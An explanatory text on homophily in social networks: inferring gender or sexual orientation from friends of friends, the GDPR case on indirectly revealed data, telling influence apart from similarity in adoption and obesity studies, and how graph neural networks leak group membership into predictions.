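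A gay man who states his orientation makes his closeted friends easier to identify, but nobody can reasonably ask him to hide it for their sake. It is easier to justify limits on the companies that collect such statements and draw inferences from them.

### Indirectly revealed data in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about a person's sexual orientation, with some exceptions. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether this prohibition also covers data from which someone could infer that orientation.

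Lithuania required the heads of bodies that received public money to declare their private interests. The law called for much of each declaration to be published online, including the name of a spouse, cohabitee or partner. Lithuania's ethics commission found that a man identified as OT had failed to file a declaration, and the dispute reached the Court. A partner's name usually indicates the partner's sex, so readers could often infer the sexual orientation of both people.

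The Court held that publishing data liable to disclose sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing sensitive data. The GDPR refers to data "revealing" race or political opinions but to data "concerning" sexual orientation, and the Court acknowledged that "concerning" seems to imply a more direct link. It rejected the distinction because the GDPR defines data "concerning" health to include data that "reveal" a person's state of health, and because a narrow reading would undermine the stronger protection that the law gives to sensitive data. The Court also ruled against publishing partners' names in this way, since a general reference to "a partner" and the partner's relevant interests seemed sufficient to prevent conflicts of interest.

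Inside Privacy, a legal blog, called the interpretation very broad and expected it to significantly affect organisations that process personal data. It is less clear how far it applies to social networks, because the judgment sets no threshold for how probable an inference must be. A partner's name usually supports a confident deduction, while a list of friends gives only a probability. If any data that change the probability count as sensitive, almost every contact list is sensitive, but if only near-certain deductions count, most predictions from friends fall outside the rule.

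The Court also did not have to consider wrong predictions. If a program labels a straight man gay because of his friends, he may suffer the same discrimination as a gay man, even though his data revealed nothing true about his orientation.

The case concerned publication, not inferences that a company keeps to itself. But the Court referred to the "processing" of data that indirectly reveal sensitive information, and under the GDPR processing includes collecting, combining and using data. If the rule covers unpublished inferences, a company that relies on consent needs the explicit consent of the person concerned. A friend who uploads a contact list cannot give that consent for the people in it.

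## Inferring gender from friends of friends at 97 colleges

At the small college that Zheleva and Getoor studied, guessing a student's gender from that of most of their Facebook friends was no more accurate than chance. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, found equally weak gender homophily across American colleges, but showed that gender could still be predicted. They used Facebook friendships from September 2005 at 97 colleges, having excluded three from the original 100 because more than 98% of their users were women.

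Their homophily index is the share of a group's ties that are to members of the same group. At Amherst College, with 1,015 women and 1,017 men, it was 0.55 for women and 0.51 for men, which gives Coleman indices of only about 0.10 and 0.02. The index was also close to the group's share of students at the other colleges. In the Scientific American interview *Friends of Friends Can Reveal Hidden Information about a Person*, Ugander said the project began with the puzzle of why predictions based on friends of friends worked despite such weak homophily.

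### Preferences that cancel out

Imagine a college with equal numbers of women and men, where everyone names the same number of friends. Half the women and half the men name women 80% of the time. The others name women only 20% of the time. On average, women and men both name women half the time, so people match the friends they name in gender 50% of the time, exactly as chance would produce. But two people named by the same person match 68% of the time:

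0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Altenburger and Ugander call this kind of variation, in which some people strongly favour one gender as friends whatever their own, monophily, or "love of one". Here friends of friends are more alike than friends, because the variation between people adds similarity beyond what the average preference would produce. In the earlier calculation for the example network, everyone in a group had the same preferences, and friends of friends were less alike than friends. With equal numbers of women and men and no homophily, two people named by the same person match with probability 0.5 + 2V, where V is the variance of people's preferences (0.09 in this example).

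An observer can use this to infer someone's gender from the people who name them. Being named by a person who favours women multiplies the odds of being a woman by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Someone named by two such people has a 94% chance of being a woman. The observer needs to know which gender the namers favour, not their own gender, and can infer this preference from the other people they name. If someone has named four known women and no known men, the odds are 256 to 1 that they favour women.

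Homophily is zero in this college because half the people favour their own gender and half favour the other. Two opposite tendencies also hid much of the sorting by sex among adults' confidants.

Shared settings could not produce this pattern by themselves. Suppose half the courses are 80% women and half are 80% men, and students choose friends at random within their course. Friends and friends of friends would both match in gender 68% of the time. If a college's courses or teams are sorted by gender but friends there match little more often than by chance, something must offset the sorting, such as students who mostly befriend the other gender. The Facebook data do not show what offset it. Altenburger and Ugander use "preference" for anything that skews a person's friendships toward one gender, including opportunity.

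### Testing for variation beyond chance

Even if all women had the same preferences, some would have more female friends than others by chance. If each friend of a woman is female with probability h, the number of women among her d friends has a variance of d × h × (1 − h). Altenburger and Ugander compared this with the actual variance. At all 97 colleges, they found significantly more variation than chance would produce, among both women and men.

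They measured the excess with a number φ (phi), defined so that the variance becomes

d × h × (1 − h) × [1 + (d − 1)φ].

A φ of 0 means that everyone in the group has the same preference. It is 0.36 in the imaginary college but was only 0.04 for both women and men at Amherst. For a student with 75 friends, about the average across the colleges, a φ of 0.04 rather than 0 raises the standard deviation of the number of female friends from about four to about nine. The underlying preferences have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, so most students were within ten points of their group's average. At most a minority, therefore, had the "extreme" preferences described in the 2017 paper.

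With a φ of 0.04 and no homophily, two friends of the same person match in gender only 52% of the time. This small excess over 50% is useful because people have so many friends of friends. Someone with 75 friends, each with 75 friends, has more than 5,000 two-step connections. If the friends were independent pieces of evidence, these connections would be enough to predict gender correctly more than 90% of the time. In practice, friends come in clusters, so the accuracy is lower.

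Monophily can also occur alongside strong homophily. *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends* (Altenburger and Ugander, 2018) found that about 90% of links in a network of political blogs joined blogs of the same political side, but φ was still about 0.2. Some liberal blogs linked mostly to conservative ones, and vice versa. The paper found no significant monophily in a small terrorist communication network.

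### One-step and two-step methods

The simplest one-step method is majority vote, which scores people by the share of women among their friends whose gender is known. Label spreading extends this by passing known labels along chains of friends, so people with few labelled friends also get an informed score. Both methods assume that friends tend to have the same gender.

A two-step vote predicts a user's gender from the genders of their friends' friends, counting each person once for every friend they share with the user. One weakness is that friends with many friends dominate the count. Suppose a user has one friend with 150 known female and 150 known male friends, and another with 20 known female friends and no known male ones. The two-step vote gives a score of 170/320, or 53% female, although the second friend is much stronger evidence that the user is female.

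LINK, which Zheleva and Getoor introduced in 2009, handles this better. It is a logistic regression with one input for each person in the network, recording whether the user is friends with that person. The model learns a weight for every person from the users whose gender is known. It may look like a one-step method because its inputs are a user's direct friends, but the weight on a friend depends mainly on who else is friends with them. Altenburger and Ugander show this with a simpler version of LINK, which treats friends as independent evidence. When the data contain equal numbers of women and men, each friend multiplies the odds that the user is a woman by approximately

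(known female friends + 1) / (known male friends + 1).

The formula does not use the friend's own gender. In the example, the friend with 300 friends leaves the odds unchanged, and the friend with 20 multiplies them by 21. The resulting probability that the user is a woman is 95%.

To test whether monophily alone could make these methods work, Altenburger and Ugander modified the stochastic block model, a standard network model that gives every same-group pair one probability of a tie and every mixed pair another. In their version, each person has their own rates of same-group and other-group ties, drawn from a distribution around the average. All the methods worked well when the network had homophily but no monophily. When it had monophily but no homophily, the one-step methods had no predictive power, while the two-step vote and LINK performed strongly.

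The real colleges fit this account. One-step predictions were better at colleges with more homophily, and two-step predictions were better at those with more monophily.

### How accurate the predictions were

Altenburger and Ugander mainly reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. The two-step vote had a considerably higher AUC than the one-step vote across the colleges.

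At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the two-step vote had the higher AUC, but the one-step vote was more accurate when the researchers set the cut-off for predicting a gender by its share of the students. Averaging over thousands of friends of friends gives everyone a similar score, so a slightly misplaced cut-off can mislabel many people. A method can therefore rank people well but label them badly, unless the observer knows the gender of enough people to choose a good cut-off.

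*Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (Lim, Hohne and colleagues, 2021) later measured accuracy on Pennsylvania State University's network from the same Facebook data, and on Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users. The same group's *New Benchmarks for Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021) added European users of the music service Deezer. The group trained each method on half the users, used a quarter to choose settings, and tested it on the remaining quarter.

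| Correct predictions of gender | Penn State | Pokec | Deezer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step label spreading | 63.2% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| Two-step label spreading | 74.1% | 76.8% | 57.0% |
| LINK | 80.8% | 80.5% | 57.7% |
| Profile data without the network | 73.6% | 62.4% | 66.6% |

On Pokec, friendships were slightly more common between the genders than within them, and one-step label spreading was barely better than guessing. LINK predicted gender correctly four times out of five, using nothing from the profiles except the known genders. It was also more accurate than predictions from profile data at Penn State, where the profiles included a student's major, dormitory and high school.

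Deezer is an important exception, where going from one step to two added almost nothing. This may be because Deezer users vary little in which gender they favour. It may also be because they had fewer than seven ties each on average, compared with about 66 at Penn State, and weak evidence from each friend adds up only if there are many friends. The artists that users liked predicted their gender better than the network did.

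### When a survey limits the choices

The Add Health school survey let pupils name up to five boys and five girls, which limited how strongly they could appear to favour either gender. Altenburger and Ugander found that pupils' choices varied less than chance would produce, the opposite of monophily.

But the survey did not limit who could name a pupil. Some pupils were named almost entirely by girls, and others almost entirely by boys. Two pupils who name the same person therefore tend to match in gender, which is the reverse of the situation in the imaginary college. If every girl in a school names the same boy and few boys do, naming him is strong evidence of being a girl. LINK could predict gender accurately from this pattern, provided its data recorded who had named whom.

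When the researchers ignored the direction of the nominations, LINK did worse, and the one-step vote beat the two-step vote in the school they examined most closely. Mixing the choices pupils made with those they received probably hid much of the variation. The learned weights in that school also suggested that ordinary homophily contributed to the predictions, which fits the strong preference for same-sex friends found in other school studies.

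### Later work on monophily

*The Paradox of Second-Order Homophily in Networks* (2021) describes a related effect, using the example of a school with juniors and seniors. The senior friends of seniors have a larger share of senior friends, on average, than the senior friends of juniors. Suppose every senior has ten friends, and half the seniors have eight senior friends while the other half have two. A senior with eight senior friends appears on eight seniors' friend lists but two juniors' lists. The senior friends on seniors' lists therefore have 68% senior friends on average, while those on juniors' lists have 32%. This means a friend's other friendships can be used to predict a person's group even when the friend's own group can't.

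Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood Transformer*, built a graph neural network in which people who share a friend exchange information directly. They argue that friends of friends are similar in networks with and without homophily, and that this pattern seems to be universal. Their model outperformed the methods they compared it with on ten benchmark networks, five of which have strong homophily.

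Their argument uses "monophily" for any similarity between friends of friends, but homophily alone can produce such similarity, as in the example network. The benchmark results are also inconclusive, because the model can learn to behave like an ordinary graph neural network where that works better. Deezer is still a reason to doubt that two-step methods help everywhere.

### Low homophily does not protect an attribute

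An attribute can be inferred even when friends have only a weak tendency to share it. Stanford News (2018) described gender as easier to hide online than age, race or political views until researchers looked at friends of friends. A check of whether a dataset is safe to release should therefore test predictions from friends of friends as well as measure homophily. Altenburger and Ugander also note that limiting how many friends of each gender people can name, as Add Health did, does not guarantee privacy.

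Users can do little by themselves to prevent this inference. They could choose friends whose own friends are evenly mixed by gender, but they would need to know the genders of hundreds of people, and those friends' networks could change later. An attacker also needs a lot of information, because LINK has to learn from known gender labels in the same network. Its weights are tied to particular people, so they can't be used at another college. Lim and colleagues expect that most of those able and motivated to predict gender on this scale are social media companies and governments.

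Inferring gender may pose little practical danger, since a first name often reveals it. The result matters more for attributes that names and profiles do not disclose, but the college study did not test whether those attributes show the same pattern.

Its tests also depended on favourable conditions. Altenburger and Ugander removed students who had not stated a gender, on average 8.3% of each network, and then hid the labels of others at random. As with sexual orientation, this kind of test cannot show how accurate the methods are for people who choose to withhold their gender. The tests also treated gender as binary, so the results don't show how well the methods work for people who are neither women nor men. The friendships date from 2005, when Facebook's users were mainly of college age, so they are a poor guide to how accurate the methods would be on Facebook today.

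### Measuring homophily from predicted attributes

When a network lacks demographic data, researchers often predict the missing attributes to measure homophily. *Going beyond accuracy* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2020) shows that the resulting estimates can be badly wrong even when most predictions are right.

Suppose a program mislabels a random tenth of each group in the example network. The measured assortativity coefficient falls by nearly half, from 0.50 to 0.27. The errors are random within each group but correlated along ties, because minority members are mostly tied to one another and those who are mislabelled all count as majority, so the same error tends to occur at both ends of a tie.

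Errors can also cluster for social reasons. Berry and colleagues give the example of a program that labels everyone named Leslie a woman, because most Leslies in the population are women. In a community where Leslie is usually a man's name, the program will mistake a male Leslie's friendships with other men for friendships between men and women.

In simulated networks of 4,000 people, members of one group had an average of 59% of their ties inside the group. Three models had almost the same AUC on these networks, between 0.846 and 0.853, but their average errors in measuring this share ranged from 0.8% to 17.6%. An underestimate of 17.6% turns 59% into about 49%. The group made up about half the network, so a researcher using the worst model would have found no homophily.

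In another simulation, where mistakes were related to people's number of ties, the measured share was instead too high, by up to 11%. A program that predicts attributes by giving people the most common label among their friends also makes friends look alike, so a researcher who then measures homophily will partly be measuring the program's assumption.

*Estimating Homophily in Social Networks Using Dyadic Predictions* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021) recommends predicting whether both people in a tie belong to the group, instead of predicting each person's group separately. This gives an unbiased estimate if researchers can train the model on a random sample of ties. A random sample of people is not a substitute, because people with many friends account for more of the ties. Without a random sample, the method can fail badly. In one of the 2020 simulations, it overestimated the same-group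 share by 62%.

When a random sample of ties is impractical, Berry and colleagues suggest predicting a person's group separately for each of their ties, using information about both the person and the friend. This "ego–alter" method was slightly biased in most of their simulations, but its overall error was usually lower than that of predicting ties directly. Even adding each person's number of ties to an ordinary model removed much of the bias.

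Labelling people one at a time is still common. *Effects of higher-order interactions and homophily on information access inequality* (2025) used two commercial services to infer the gender of legislators and scientists from their names. It kept the services' confidence scores as probabilities, which preserves some of the uncertainty. The two services largely agreed, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, since both could make the same mistake about a name like Leslie. Researchers need to check the predictions on pairs of connected people whose genders they know to find out whether such errors distort the measured homophily.

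## Influence or similarity: the spread of a Yahoo application

Friends' genders can help to predict a person's gender without causing it. The cause of shared behaviour is less obvious. People whose friends use an app are more likely to use it themselves, either because friends influence one another or because similar people become friends and would have behaved alike anyway. The difference doesn't matter for predicting who uses the app, but it does matter to a company that pays one person to use it in the hope that friends will follow.

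Suppose an app in the example network plays radio in a language that only the minority speaks. Half of the minority install it, each deciding alone, and nobody in the majority does. Of the users' friends, 60% are also in the minority, so a friend of someone with the app has a 30% chance of having it too. For a friend of someone without it, the chance is about 8%. A friend's use of the app is therefore a good predictor of whether a person has it, but giving the app to one more person would not lead anyone else to install it.

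Comparing people within the same group would reveal this, because half of the minority have the app whether or not their friends do. In real data, it is hard to know which groups to use.

### Matching on 46 characteristics

*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) studied Yahoo Go, a mobile application launched in July 2007. The data covered 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger and included the day each adopter started using Go. The sample consisted of 532,365 adopters and a random 2% of the messenger's users, along with both groups' contacts up to two steps away.

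Two patterns looked like contagion but could also have come from similarity between friends. Adopters had five times as high a share of adopters among their contacts as non-adopters did. Friends were two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would be if adoption dates were shuffled at random. Two friends who both like new gadgets, for example, may install an app in the same week even if neither mentions it to the other.

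To allow for such similarities, the researchers calculated each user's propensity score, the probability that the user has an adopter friend, given 46 recorded characteristics such as location, type of phone and the kinds of web page the user read. They paired each user who had an adopter friend with a user who had none but had nearly the same score, dropped the poorest matches, and compared how many people in each group adopted Go. Two people with the same score can differ in many ways, but over many pairs the recorded characteristics should balance out. The researchers repeated the comparison for people with two, three, and four or more adopter friends, and also with randomly chosen partners.

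In the first two-week period, people with at least one adopter friend were nine times as likely to adopt as people paired with them at random, but only about three times as likely as people matched to them. For those with four or more adopter friends, the random comparison gave an estimate about seven times as large as the matched one. According to the abstract, earlier methods overestimated influence by 300–700%, but estimates three to seven times as large are 200–600% higher.

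Aral and colleagues also used the matched partners to estimate how many people with adopter friends would have adopted anyway. They attributed just over half of these people's adoptions to homophily and at most 49.8% to influence. If people with adopter friends were three times as likely to adopt as their partners, a third of their adoptions would have happened anyway, and the other two thirds could be attributed to influence. The 49.8% figure therefore implies a typical ratio closer to two over the whole period. Neither percentage covers people who adopted Go before any of their friends did.

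The error from ignoring homophily was largest in the early weeks, when adopters were especially similar to one another, so a marketer planning a campaign then would have had the most misleading evidence. In the random comparison, each additional adopter friend also appeared to matter more than the last, because people with many adopter friends were unusually similar to those friends to begin with. With matching, each additional friend mattered about as much as the last or less.

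The 49.8% is an upper bound because friends may share things that the data omit, such as exposure to the same advertisement. Such omissions can matter. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) inferred people's preferences in another online network from their earlier adoptions. Matching on those preferences reduced the apparent role of influence more than matching on observable characteristics did.

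The bound is not certain, though, because the characteristics include recent behaviour, which friends may already have affected. If a friend's enthusiasm for Go first led someone to read more news on their phone, matching that person with an equally keen news reader would remove some real influence from the estimate. The result may also not apply to a messaging app, which, unlike Go, becomes more useful when friends join.

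### When the shared trait is unrecorded

Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that a larger dataset would not have solved the problem of omitted traits. A diagram of two friends, Anna and Ben, can illustrate this with five boxes. The top two represent how keen each of them is on running, which nobody has recorded. The middle one represents their friendship. The bottom two represent whether Ben ran a race last year and whether Anna runs one this year.

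Arrows run from causes to effects. Each person's keenness has one arrow to the friendship, because keen runners befriend each other, and one to that person's racing. The arrow in dispute runs from Ben's race to Anna's and stands for influence. Without it, there is still a route between the two races:

Ben's race ← Ben's keenness → friendship ← Anna's keenness → Anna's race.

The argument follows this route from left to right:

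1. Ben's race last year is evidence that Ben is keen on running.
2. Ben and Anna are friends, so it is also evidence that Anna is keen.
3. Keen people race more often, so it is evidence that Anna will race this year.

The second step works only because the analyst has selected pairs of friends. In a random pair of people, one person's keenness does not help predict the other's, but a study of influence between friends has to use pairs of friends.

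Controlling for Anna's own record would not be enough to separate influence from similarity. Suppose half of all people are keen on racing, keen people enter a race in any given year with probability one half, everyone else never does, and friends are always equally keen. Among people who did not race last year, those whose friend raced last year have a 50% chance of racing this year, and those whose friend did not have a 10% chance. Friends have no influence in this example. The chances differ because a friend's race is evidence that the person is keen, which the person's own record did not show.

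Real influence could produce the same two percentages, and observing more people would only make them more precise. Shalizi and Thomas show that similarity in hidden traits can still look like influence if the analyst adds a third person or allows the traits to change over time. Assuming that all the relationships are linear does not solve the problem either. The analyst would need to record every shared trait that affects the behaviour, or every shared trait that affects friendship. The Yahoo study's 46 characteristics need to cover one of these two sets.

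Influence and homophily together can also make a group trait look like the cause of a choice. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a segregated network in which people's choices were initially unrelated to their group. At each step, one person almost always copied the choice of a randomly chosen neighbour. One choice soon became associated with one group, and the association later reversed. Racial groups could therefore develop different tastes through copying alone, and a program that predicts taste from race might work for a while and then fail.

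### The dispute over obesity

Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, studied a network of 12,067 people from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town and their descendants. Participants had named a close friend who would know where to find them if the study lost touch. If that friend became obese between examinations, the participant's chance of becoming obese was 57% higher (95% confidence interval 6% to 123%). If the two had named each other, it was 171% higher (59% to 326%). The association was not significant when only the friend had named the participant, or between immediate neighbours.

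The analysis adjusted for age, sex, education and both people's obesity at the previous examination. Adjusting for the friend's earlier obesity accounts for obese people choosing obese friends, but not for people choosing friends who share traits the study didn't record. Elizabeth Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and whose injuries also change their weight.

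Christakis and Fowler's main argument for influence was based on the direction of the ties. If an unrecorded factor made friends gain weight together, they argued, it should not matter who had named whom. In response, Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who had no influence on one another but tended to name as friends people with middling values of a hidden trait. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the two directions differed in the way Christakis and Fowler had expected influence to produce, compared with 50% expected by chance.

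Christakis and Fowler replied in *Social Contagion Theory* (2011), a review of their own work, that this requires special conditions, which they doubted were common. People named as friends would have to differ systematically in the hidden trait from the people who name them, and the trait's relation to weight would have to vary across its range. The Framingham evidence on direction is also imprecise, because the confidence intervals for mutual and one-way friendships overlap.

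They had better evidence against a shared environment. The association was as strong between friends who lived hundreds of miles apart as between those who lived close together, so a local cause such as a new fast-food restaurant could not easily explain it. This is weaker evidence against homophily, because people who remain close friends across hundreds of miles may be unusually alike.

In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) tested the general method on conditions that friends are unlikely to pass on. They used data on 4,300 to 5,400 adolescents from the Add Health school survey.

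| Outcome | Association with the friend's outcome | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acne problems | odds multiplied by 1.62 | 0.91 to 2.89 |
| Headaches | odds multiplied by 1.47 | 0.93 to 2.33 |
| Height | 0.18 cm for each cm of the friend's height | 0.15 to 0.26 |

All three associations became smaller and statistically insignificant after adjustment for the pupils' environment. The abstract describes the original associations as significant, but only the one for height meets the usual 5% standard. The confidence intervals for acne and headaches include 1, the value for no association.

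Christakis and Fowler made this objection in *Social Contagion Theory*, and added that the effects were much smaller than those for obesity. That is doubtful for acne, where the odds rose by 62%, although odds ratios exaggerate differences in risk when a condition is common. They also suggested that the effects could be real, because pupils might be more willing to report headaches if their friends complain of them, and friends who share habits of diet, exercise or smoking might grow at similar rates. But if shared habits explain the result for height, a friend's height reflects those habits and has no effect of its own.

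The height result shows that the method can find "contagion" where there is probably none, but it does not show that the obesity result is wrong. Christakis and Fowler cite Tyler VanderWeele's analysis of how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away each finding. The findings for height, acne and headaches were easy to explain away, while those for obesity and giving up smoking were "reasonably robust". They also cite simulations by Iwashyna and colleagues in which the method detected influence reliably even though people chose friends by an unrecorded trait related to the outcome. Shalizi and Thomas proved that bias is possible but did not show that it is large. However, neither VanderWeele's calculation nor a simulation can establish how strong the unrecorded traits in Framingham were.

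Any influence on weight may be small. Fowler and Christakis (2008) analysed Add Health data in *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks*, a reply to a separate paper on obesity by the same critics. Each additional point in a named friend's body mass index was associated with an additional 0.033 points in the pupil's own, and adjusting for trends within schools did not change this.

### What randomised experiments establish

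An experiment can remove the link that similarity creates between Ben's entering a race and Anna's entering one, by randomising either Ben's behaviour or the friendship. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to pay Ben's entry fee. Whether Ben is paid is then unrelated to how keen he or Anna is. If, over many such pairs, friends of people who were paid enter races more often than friends of people who were not, then, chance aside, the payments must have caused the difference.

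In *Social Contagion Theory*, Christakis and Fowler accept that experiments support causal conclusions more securely, and they describe two of their own. In laboratory games where players decided how much to contribute to a common good, cooperative behaviour spread up to three steps from its source. A randomised trial of political mobilisation with 61 million Facebook users found statistically significant influence between people. Even a tiny effect can be statistically significant in a trial that large, so the finding establishes that influence exists but not that it is strong.

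*Product diffusion through on-demand information-seeking behaviour* applies the idea to a new product. The researchers gave information about it to randomly selected people and tracked its adoption with unique voucher codes. Random selection prevents the first recipients from being unusually keen or well connected. But the people they passed the information to were not a random group, and some might have heard of the product anyway.

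Randomly assigning ties measures the effect of being tied to a particular kind of person, which may differ from the effect of that person's behaviour. Aral and colleagues mention research on randomly assigned roommates at Dartmouth College. Suppose such a study found that students drank more if their roommate had been a heavy drinker before college. The roommate's drinking might be the cause, but so might something that goes with it, such as having more money or staying up late. The college would know the effect of changing who shares a room, but not of persuading one roommate to drink less.

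Experiments also measure influence only for the behaviour and setting they study. Influence on voting is poor evidence about obesity, and researchers cannot make randomly chosen people obese. They could offer a weight-loss programme to randomly chosen people and weigh those people's friends, but this would measure the spread of weight loss rather than weight gain.

### Methods without an experiment

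Without randomisation, researchers need assumptions to separate influence from similarity. One approach is to compare two people who are equally similar to a third, when only one of them can influence that person. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study by Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis that compared how men were affected by the death of a wife and the death of an ex-wife. If men resemble both women equally, and an ex-wife's death has no effect of its own, any stronger association with the wife's death is due to the loss itself.

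*Estimating Peer Influence in Multilayer Networks* (2026) uses people further away in the network to estimate influence on smoking among pupils. Suppose Anna's friend Ben is in another grade and has a classmate, Carl, who has no tie to Anna. Something in Carl's background makes him more likely to smoke, and his smoking may lead Ben, and then Anna, to smoke. If Carl's background predicts Anna's smoking, this is taken as evidence of influence along the chain.

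The method assumes that Carl's background has no other connection with Anna's smoking. But friends of friends can be alike even without influence, as they are in the example network, though less alike than direct friends. Using friends of friends therefore reduces the problem of homophily but does not remove it, and the paper claims only to mitigate it.

*Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025) uses the order in which people make choices they cannot undo to estimate peer effects. Order is not enough if everyone has a tie to everyone else, because the first person to adopt exposes all the others at once. The method therefore needs a sparse network or one that divides into separate blocks. It also assumes that there is no unrecorded confounding and that people's waiting times are independent apart from influence. An advertisement that prompted two friends to adopt on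 the same day would violate the second assumption.

Two other methods rely more directly on recorded data. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Networks under Unknown Exposure Mappings* (2025) does not require researchers to know how several friends' treatments combine. It notes that selecting connected people makes their traits correlated, as in the second step of Shalizi and Thomas's argument. This is not a problem if the recorded characteristics of people and their friends account for everything that links treatment to outcome, which is the condition most in doubt.

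*When Interference Graphs Evolve* (2026) allows ties to change over time, and repeats Shalizi and Thomas's conclusion that separating contagion from correlation between peers takes additional assumptions. It assumes, among other things, that people with any given history have some chance of each combination being compared of treatment, exposure through friends and change in the network. Strong homophily makes this assumption hard to satisfy. If every keen runner has running friends, there are no keen runners without running friends to compare them with.

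Researchers could also infer the hidden trait from the network and control for it, so the same kind of inference that threatens people's privacy would help to measure influence. Shalizi and Thomas suggested using a network's clusters for this, but warned that some confounding generally remains unless the clusters capture all the relevant similarity.

With any of these methods, researchers still need to know what the data omit. In his online notes *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, last updated in April 2025, Shalizi writes that he is convinced influence happens, but that most social-scientific studies of it provide no information. The second judgment seems too harsh for the Yahoo study, which showed that much of an apparent contagion disappeared under better comparisons, though it could not establish how much of the rest was real.

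### Uses that need correlation and uses that need cause

A lasting correlation is enough to forecast how many people will install an app, or to guess a person's gender or sexual orientation from who their friends are.

A plan to change one person's behaviour by changing another's depends on the causal effect of one on the other. Health programmes that count benefits to friends rely on such an effect, and police who intervene with people because of their contacts may do so too. Fowler and Christakis give the example of spending $500 to help one person stop smoking. If one of that person's contacts then stops, and one of the contact's contacts does too, three people have stopped for about $167 each. But if half of the apparent effect at each step is due to homophily, the expected number who stop is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25, or 1.75, at about $286 each.

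Advertisers can need causal knowledge even when they do not rely on friends' influence. The people most likely to install an app may be those who would install it without seeing an advertisement. To spend its money well, a company needs to know whose behaviour the advertisement would change, and a model that predicts who will install the app does not show this.

A company's own actions can also spoil a correlation that it uses only for prediction. In the example at the start of this section, 100 minority members have the radio app. Suppose the company installs it on the phones of 100 randomly chosen majority members. Only 10% of these majority members' friends are in the minority, so only 5% of their friends have chosen the app. Across all 200 people who now have the app, the share of friends who have chosen it is 17.5%, and a program that still predicts 30% will be wrong.

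## Graph neural networks on social data: who gets the wrong prediction

A vote among friends uses only one fact about each friend, such as their gender or whether they have an app. A graph neural network can use everything in the friends' profiles, and it learns from examples how to combine that information. This often makes predictions more accurate, but it also brings information about race, sex or region into a prediction even if nobody gives the model those attributes. Some groups can also get most of the gain in accuracy.

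### How message passing works

The model starts with a list of numbers for each person, which might record age, years of schooling and hobbies. It then updates everyone's list by an operation called message passing. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a popular design, one round works as follows:

1. Average the lists of a person's friends, usually together with the person's own list.
2. Multiply the average by a table of weights to get a new list.
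3. Replace any negative numbers in the new list with zero, or apply a similar function.

Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, write the first two steps as

hᵢ = (1/d) Σ W xⱼ,

where the sum runs over person i's d friends, xⱼ is friend j's list and W is the table of weights.

After one round, a person's list reflects their friends, and after two it also reflects their friends' friends. Most models stop after one to three rounds. A last layer then converts the list into a probability for each possible label, such as each field of work. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the people whose labels are known. Because the same weights apply to everyone, the model learns one rule for turning a neighbourhood into a prediction. Training favours a rule that suits the most common kinds of neighbourhood.

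In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network in which using ties improved predictions much more for some people than for others. It had 5,000 people, split equally between two groups, with two equally common labels in each group. A model that ignored ties classified 79% of people correctly, and a GCN, which uses them, classified 87% correctly. For people in the first group with the first label, accuracy rose from 82% to 95%. For people in the second group with the same label, it rose from 77% to only 79%. One difference was that the researchers had made ties twice as likely among the first set of people as among the second.

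### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Suppose a company deletes everyone's group label from the example network before training a model, but keeps a score for each person's taste in music. Minority members score half a standard deviation higher on average, and the scores are otherwise random. The score is a weak clue to a person's group, since a random minority member outscores a random majority member 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups scored alike.

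Message passing strengthens the clue. Suppose everyone has ten friends and the model averages the friends' scores. On average, six of a minority member's friends are in the minority, compared with one of a majority member's, so the gap between the groups shrinks to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 times its original size. But averaging ten scores also divides the standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2. Relative to the standard deviation, the gap is therefore 0.5 × 3.2, or about 1.6 times, as large as before, and a minority member now has a higher average than a majority member 71% of the time.

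A second round of averaging halves the gap between the groups again. But if the ten friends have 100 different friends between them, the noise falls to a tenth of its original level, so the gap relative to the noise is 2.5 times what it was at the start. In general, averaging a weak clue over d friends multiplies this ratio by √d times the Coleman index, if the index is the same for both groups. With an index of 0.5, the friends' average score is a better clue to a person's group than the person's own score if they have more than four friends.

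Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, used artificial networks with strong homophily by group and varied how clearly people's data recorded their group. When they cut this signal to a quarter, most measures of unfairness stayed the same or fell by only a couple of per cent in models that blend a person's data with their friends'. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) likewise warns that repeated rounds of blending can reinforce the link between people's group and their ties even when the inputs leave the group out.

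Leaked group information can make predictions unfair if group and label are also correlated in the training data. If majority members in the data have good credit more often than minority members, a model can reduce its errors by treating signs of minority membership as signs of bad credit. It will then underrate minority members whose credit is good.

### FairGNN and the Pokec data

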